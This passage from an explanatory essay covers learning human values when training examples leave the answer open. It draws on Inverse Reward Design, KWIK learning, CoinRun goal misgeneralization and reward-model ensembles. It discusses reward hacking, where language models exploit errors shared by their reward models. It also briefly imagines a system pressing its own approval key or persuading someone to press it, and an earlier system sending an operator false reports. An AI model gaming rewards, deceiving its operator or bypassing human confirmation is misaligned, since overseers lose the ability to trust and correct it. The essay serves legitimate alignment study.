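Suppose a new system learns from the complete records, and its world model is good enough to work out where the friend really was. If it attaches each verdict to what actually happened, it infers that the operator would rather abandon a friend than go without some extra comfort. The old system, which may have stored only "friend safe" in both cases, would have learned something closer to the truth.

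The verdicts were about what the operator believed, just as the owner's long walk round the living room reflected the routes she knew about. If $s$ is what happened and $b$ is what the operator believed happened, the verdict is evidence about $r(b)$, the value of the believed situation. The new system should learn $r$ from the beliefs and then apply it to $s$, so that a friend who was abandoned still counts as abandoned even if nobody finds out. To do this, it has to model human beliefs well while it learns from the verdicts, but not answer from those beliefs when someone asks what happened.

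It also has to know what $b$ was. Cameras in the hiding place would show where the friend was but not what the operator had heard about him. For that, the developers would need to have kept the old system's reports to the operator, including the false ones.

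## Detecting when the examples no longer settle the answer

If all ten shirts in the robot's old videos were freshly washed, reinterpreting the videos won't reveal where the owner wants a worn one. The robot can still avoid a confident mistake if it notices this gap, for example by keeping several reward functions that fit the stored examples and checking whether they give different answers for the new case.

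### Three explanations of ten clean shirts

Suppose the robot keeps three candidates. According to the first, the owner wants every shirt hung up. According to the second, she wants worn shirts washed. According to the third, she likes to leave a worn shirt on the chair and wear it again. All three give 10 points for hanging a clean shirt, so the ten videos fit them equally well. The robot now finds a worn shirt on the chair:

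| Action | Hang every shirt | Wash worn shirts | Rewear worn shirts | Average | Standard deviation | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang in closet | 10 | −5 | 1 | 2 | 6.2 | −5 |
| Put in the wash | −6 | 10 | −4 | 0 | 7.1 | −6 |
| Leave on chair | 0 | −1 | 4 | 1 | 2.2 | −1 |

The standard deviation measures how much the candidates' scores for an action differ. It is 0 for hanging a clean shirt and 6.2 for hanging a worn one, so the robot can tell that the worn shirt is a new kind of problem.

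Disagreement about scores doesn't always matter, though. If the candidates had given the closet 10, 20 and 30 points and everything else less than zero, the robot should hang the shirt without asking. A better test is how many points the robot can expect to gain by asking the owner. With the actual scores, if the three candidates are equally likely and the robot acts on the averages, it hangs the shirt and expects 2 points. If it asks first, it can take the best action under whichever candidate is right, which earns 10, 10 or 4 points, an average of 8. Asking therefore gains 6 points on average, and the robot should ask if the interruption loses fewer points than that.

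### Inverse Reward Design

The robot also needs to know how likely each candidate is. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to work this out when a designer has written a reward function herself. The method treats what she wrote as evidence of what she wanted, interpreted in light of the situations she had in mind.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it. A robot that takes the function literally may drive into lava.

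Let $\phi(\xi)$ list how much of each terrain a route $\xi$ crosses, and let the weights $w$ say how good or bad each terrain is, so that the route scores $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. Alice wrote the weights $\tilde w$ for a training environment $\tilde M$. Write $\tilde\phi$ for the terrain that a robot following $\tilde w$ would cross there on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she was more likely to write $\tilde w$ if it led to good routes by her true weights:

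$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)$$

As in the rug example, $\beta$ sets how competent the robot takes her to be. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

where $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the reward functions that she could have written.

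The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry of every possible $\tilde\phi$ is zero. The weight on lava therefore has no effect on the fraction, and the robot remains as uncertain about that weight as it was at the start, whereas a robot that took its reward function literally would have treated the missing penalty as a weight of zero.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps, with no lava in the training maps and lava covering 5% of each test map. With a separate detector for each terrain, their robot avoided lava far better than one that followed its given reward function literally. It also did so with no lava detector and only 50 raw numbers for each square, provided that Alice's reward function was fitted directly to those numbers. When a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, all the methods did worse, partly because the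 classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as the target.

The method relies on a suitable list of candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used only weighted sums of features, and they point out that if the features had been the colours of the squares, probably no weighted sum would have come close to what Alice wanted.

### Acting without an answer

If the owner is out, the robot could choose the action whose worst score is highest. In the table, that action is leaving the shirt on the chair, with a worst score of −1.

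This rule can go wrong because reward functions have no natural zero. Suppose training happens to add 20 points to every score under "wash worn shirts". That candidate still favours the same actions, but its scores are now never the lowest. The worst scores become 1 for the closet, −6 for the wash and 0 for the chair, so the robot hangs the worn shirt after all. The candidates would also appear to disagree about clean shirts.

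Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore compare each score with a reference point. One option is the present state, which here means leaving the shirt alone. Relative to that, the closet scores 10, −4 and −3 under the three candidates, and the wash scores −6, 11 and −8. The robot leaves the shirt alone, because it acts only if some action scores higher than doing nothing under every candidate. If it keeps many candidates, it may rarely act.

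Another reference point is the robot's typical experience in training, which pulls it towards familiar conditions. This worked best on the grid maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this was because the test maps were similar enough to the training maps to have a familiar kind of route. It would help less with the worn shirt, because hanging a shirt is the familiar thing to do.

Designers can also choose a degree of caution between the average and the worst case. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the cautious score

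$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

where the expectation runs over the candidates' scores $r$. (They write $\beta$ for $\tau$.) As $\tau$ grows, the result approaches the average, and as $\tau$ shrinks, it approaches the worst score. Subtracting a penalty for variance, another common rule, is an approximation to the same formula. For the worn shirt:

| $\tau$ | Hang in closet | Leave on chair |
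|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | −3.9 | −0.2 |

The robot hangs the shirt when $\tau = 50$ and leaves it on the chair when $\tau$ is 5 or 1. The formula doesn't determine how cautious the robot should be, and any cautious rule has a drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

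### How many questions would be enough

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues call the general problem inductive ambiguity identification in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), a MIRI research agenda. They want a system that detects when its training data leaves a classification open and asks a person only when it needs to. Because they have in mind systems for which a single mistake could be disastrous, they judge a method that gives a set of possible answers and includes the right one 95% of the time to be insufficient.

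The closest existing approach appears to be KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. The learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible. It answers when they all agree, and otherwise outputs a special symbol that means "ask a person". If the robot has three candidate rules that each give a definite answer, and one of them is right, each answer from the person eliminates at least one wrong rule, so the robot needs at most two questions.

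The number of questions the robot has to ask depends on what it has ruled out in advance. With three yes-or-no features, such as *worn*, *damp* and *black*, there are eight kinds of shirt and 256 possible rules about which kinds to hang. A robot that considers all 256 has to ask about every kind, because seven answers still leave two rules that disagree about the eighth. With ten features it would need 1,024 answers. A robot that considers fewer rules can ask fewer questions, but it may have excluded the right rule.

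Taylor and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, and their guarantees required one hypothesis to be correct. In a variant without that requirement, the number of labels needed could grow exponentially with the number of features. Taylor and colleagues also note that a system's behaviour may change the cases it meets. For example, an employer who learns that the family's message assistant answers parents might start writing like a parent.

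The form of the question matters too. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes how a person might either explain the possible categories in words and ask which one the other person meant, or produce new pictures that fall into one category but not another.

### The coin at the end of the level

Armstrong's group tried the second approach in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past monsters and lava to collect a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the standard version, in which the coin is always at the far right and is the only source of reward, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" fit the training data equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced the test of moving the coin after training, and agents tended to run past it to the end of the level.

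Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on 100,000 standard levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. They compared it with a simple program that always moved or jumped to the right. They also built two agents with an algorithm called ACE, which looks for several reward functions that explain the same data:

1. The ACE agent explored 50 levels with moved coins and saved pictures from the first 50 steps of each. It received no rewards there.
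2. The algorithm compared these pictures with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training. It produced two reward functions, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand side and reaching the coin.
3. A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of the two.
4. In the other version, a person saw one high-scoring picture for each reward function and picked the right one. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on the new levels, using that function as its reward.

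| Agent | Human answers | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 0 | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 0 | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both goals | 0 | 65.42% |
| ACE, goal chosen by a person | 1 | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent barely outperformed the program that always went right, so it was probably collecting coins only when they happened to be in its way. The ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed. One human answer raised performance by about six percentage points over the prudent version.

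Armstrong and colleagues describe the result as a more than fourfold improvement. That figure compares how far each agent beat the program that always went right (16.20 points against 3.63). The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. They give no score for an agent trained with real rewards on moved coins, so it's hard to tell how many of those misses came from the wrong goal and how many from poor play. ACE is also proprietary, so others would find the result hard to check.

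Stopping at two candidates was a human judgement. On AXRP, Armstrong described a classifier that learns from pictures of one handwritten digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every zero would separate the pictures just as well. He proposed using unlabelled data to narrow the choice. If the system later sees many pictures with a zero above a one, it can treat the top and bottom digits as separate features and ignore the rest until they also stop varying together.

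Varying the examples was a simpler remedy in this game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that the agent learned to find coins anywhere when the coin's position varied within the last fifth of each training level. This removed the ambiguity without any questions, but the developers had to know to vary the coin's position.

### Errors that every candidate shares

Reward models for language models are a harder test, because training searches for answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that a reward model can fit the comparisons it was trained on and still fail once a language model is trained to maximize its score. Developers often train several reward models and average their scores, or lower the reward where the models disagree.

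This protects against some errors and not others. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for $J$ judges whose errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the error in their average score is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, averaging five judges with unrelated errors reduces the variance to 0.2. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6, and even a thousand such judges can't reduce it below 0.5. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real reward models were equivalent to about one and a half independent ones.

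Shared errors also don't show up as disagreement. If every judge overrates long answers by two points, the scores are the same as if long answers really were two points better, so nobody can detect the error from the scores alone. Similarly, if none of the robot's candidates includes dampness, they will all give 10 points to hanging a clean, wet shirt.

Shared errors do more harm when the system chooses from more answers. Afrin and Shihab give an upper limit on how much quality the system may lose by picking the top-scoring of $K$ answers. The limit grows with $\sqrt{\log K}$, so it is about 2.2 times as high for 32 answers as for two.

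In their tests, using several reward models helped modestly. Each scoring rule picked one of 32 attempts at each of 120 maths problems. The average of five reward models picked a correct answer 10.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the best single model. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or penalising disagreement among them, gave 10.8%, which was not reliably better than the plain average. Only 3% of the attempts were correct, which left little room for the rules to differ.

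It is also unclear whether disagreement is a good way to choose what to ask people. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, in which choosing comparisons by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. Afrin and Shihab's own trial used only three training runs and was inconclusive.

The obvious remedy for shared errors is an outside check, but a program can't verify value judgements as it can answers to maths problems. When Afrin and Shihab scored answers with two further reward models from different families, their scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths and −0.21 on open-ended questions. Developers can at least avoid making the candidates too alike. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles work better when their members differ before reward training begins. That suggests starting some candidates from Llama and others from Gemma, so that the two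 models' different biases would show up as disagreement.

### Trivial questions and unsettled answers

A system that detects ambiguity perfectly could still wear out its programmers with unimportant questions. Soares imagines one that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether the human-shaped things in its plans need to have brains, the programmers have lost interest. People find it obvious that brains matter more than wind, but the training data may not show this, because everyone in the examples had a brain.

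Calculating what an answer is worth doesn't solve this. If one candidate makes happiness worthless on a calm day, a question about wind looks extremely valuable unless the system already considers that candidate unlikely. Today's language models probably do, since they have read a great deal about what people care about. Armstrong's suggestion also helps, because the system needn't ask about features that always occur together. But nobody has seen living people without brains, so unlabelled data wouldn't lead the system to ask about them, even though a very capable system might be able to make them.

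Asking the programmers also assumes that the system can still find them in its new world model. Designers can avoid part of this problem by sending every question to a fixed screen and making the system wait for a keypress. This works as long as the system can't press the key itself or persuade somebody else to press it. The person answering must also be able to see the difference between the options. One answer was enough in CoinRun because the coin was visible in the picture, but two pictures of the diamond vault might look identical.

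Finally, the person may not have an answer. The owner may never have thought about worn shirts, and her answer might depend on how the robot asks. Armstrong told AXRP that there is no "true essence of human value" for an AI to find. People have partial and sometimes contradictory preferences, which they can extend well or badly. His example of a good extension is going from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the men who wrote the phrase did not intend.

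If that is right, some disagreements among the candidates reflect an open question rather than missing data, and the system should treat the two cases differently. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes part of this distinction. Its method separately estimates how much the models disagree and how much human raters vary, and it lowers the reward for either reason, which is sensible caution during training. Once in use, the system can fill in missing data by asking the owner, but an open question may call for an action that she can easily undo, such as leaving the shirt where it is.

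### Could a safe method extend itself without limit?

*Implications of Automated Ontology Identification* presents a more general argument against expecting guarantees. It supposes that somebody has solved the problem of the diamond vault. The solution takes a finite set of easy cases, which people can judge with certainty, and produces a reporter with two properties:

- It never answers yes when the true answer is no.
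- It answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

The developers can trust the new "yes" answer, so they add the case to the easy set and run the method again. Each round adds at least one more case. If they can always train a new predictor whose internal workings contain what the next reporter needs, the process should continue until a reporter answers every case correctly.

Some of those cases depend on what people care about. Suppose a surgical robot turns somebody's dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth, so it starves. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. A method that correctly answers both "Is the dog healthy?" and "Is the diamond in the vault?" has to know what people want from dogs and from diamonds, but the easy cases contained only plain factual answers. The essay calls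 it implausible that a method could learn human values from such data and concludes that no method with both properties can exist, though it acknowledges that this isn't formally proven.

Commenters objected to generalizing from one round to every round. Success with the first easy set doesn't imply success with every larger set, and the assumption that a suitable predictor always exists becomes harder to believe as the cases get stranger. This objection is strong because assuming that such a predictor always exists means assuming most of the conclusion.

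Others proposed a reporter that is allowed to answer "ambiguous". A planner could then keep the diamond in situations where the answer is clear, and nobody would have to decide whether diamond dust counts. One objection is that recognizing ambiguity also requires knowledge of human values. Someone who has never heard of mirror-image molecules would see nothing ambiguous about a dog rebuilt from them. This objection is strong if the reporter must never be wrong, but weaker against a planner that avoids drastic changes of every kind. Such a planner would leave the dog alone without needing any information about why the change matters.

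One commenter offered a simpler argument that needs no repeated rounds. Two settings can have the same labels for all the easy cases but different right answers to one further case. A method that uses only the labels can't tell which setting it is in, so to be safe it must answer no. This is the problem of the ten clean shirts again, and it shows that labels alone can't guarantee anything about a new case. A guarantee requires a further assumption, such as a restricted list of candidates. A system built on a language model also draws on a great deal of information about human values from its training text, which may well be accurate but isn't guaranteed to be.

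It seems doubtful that a much weaker safety guarantee would lead to the same implausible result, though the paper suggests it probably would. If each round has a 99% chance of adding only correct answers, the chance that all the answers are still correct after 100 rounds is about 37%. A method could therefore be reliable enough to use for a few steps beyond the easy cases without being reliable about everything, as long as people checked its new answers before it learned from them.
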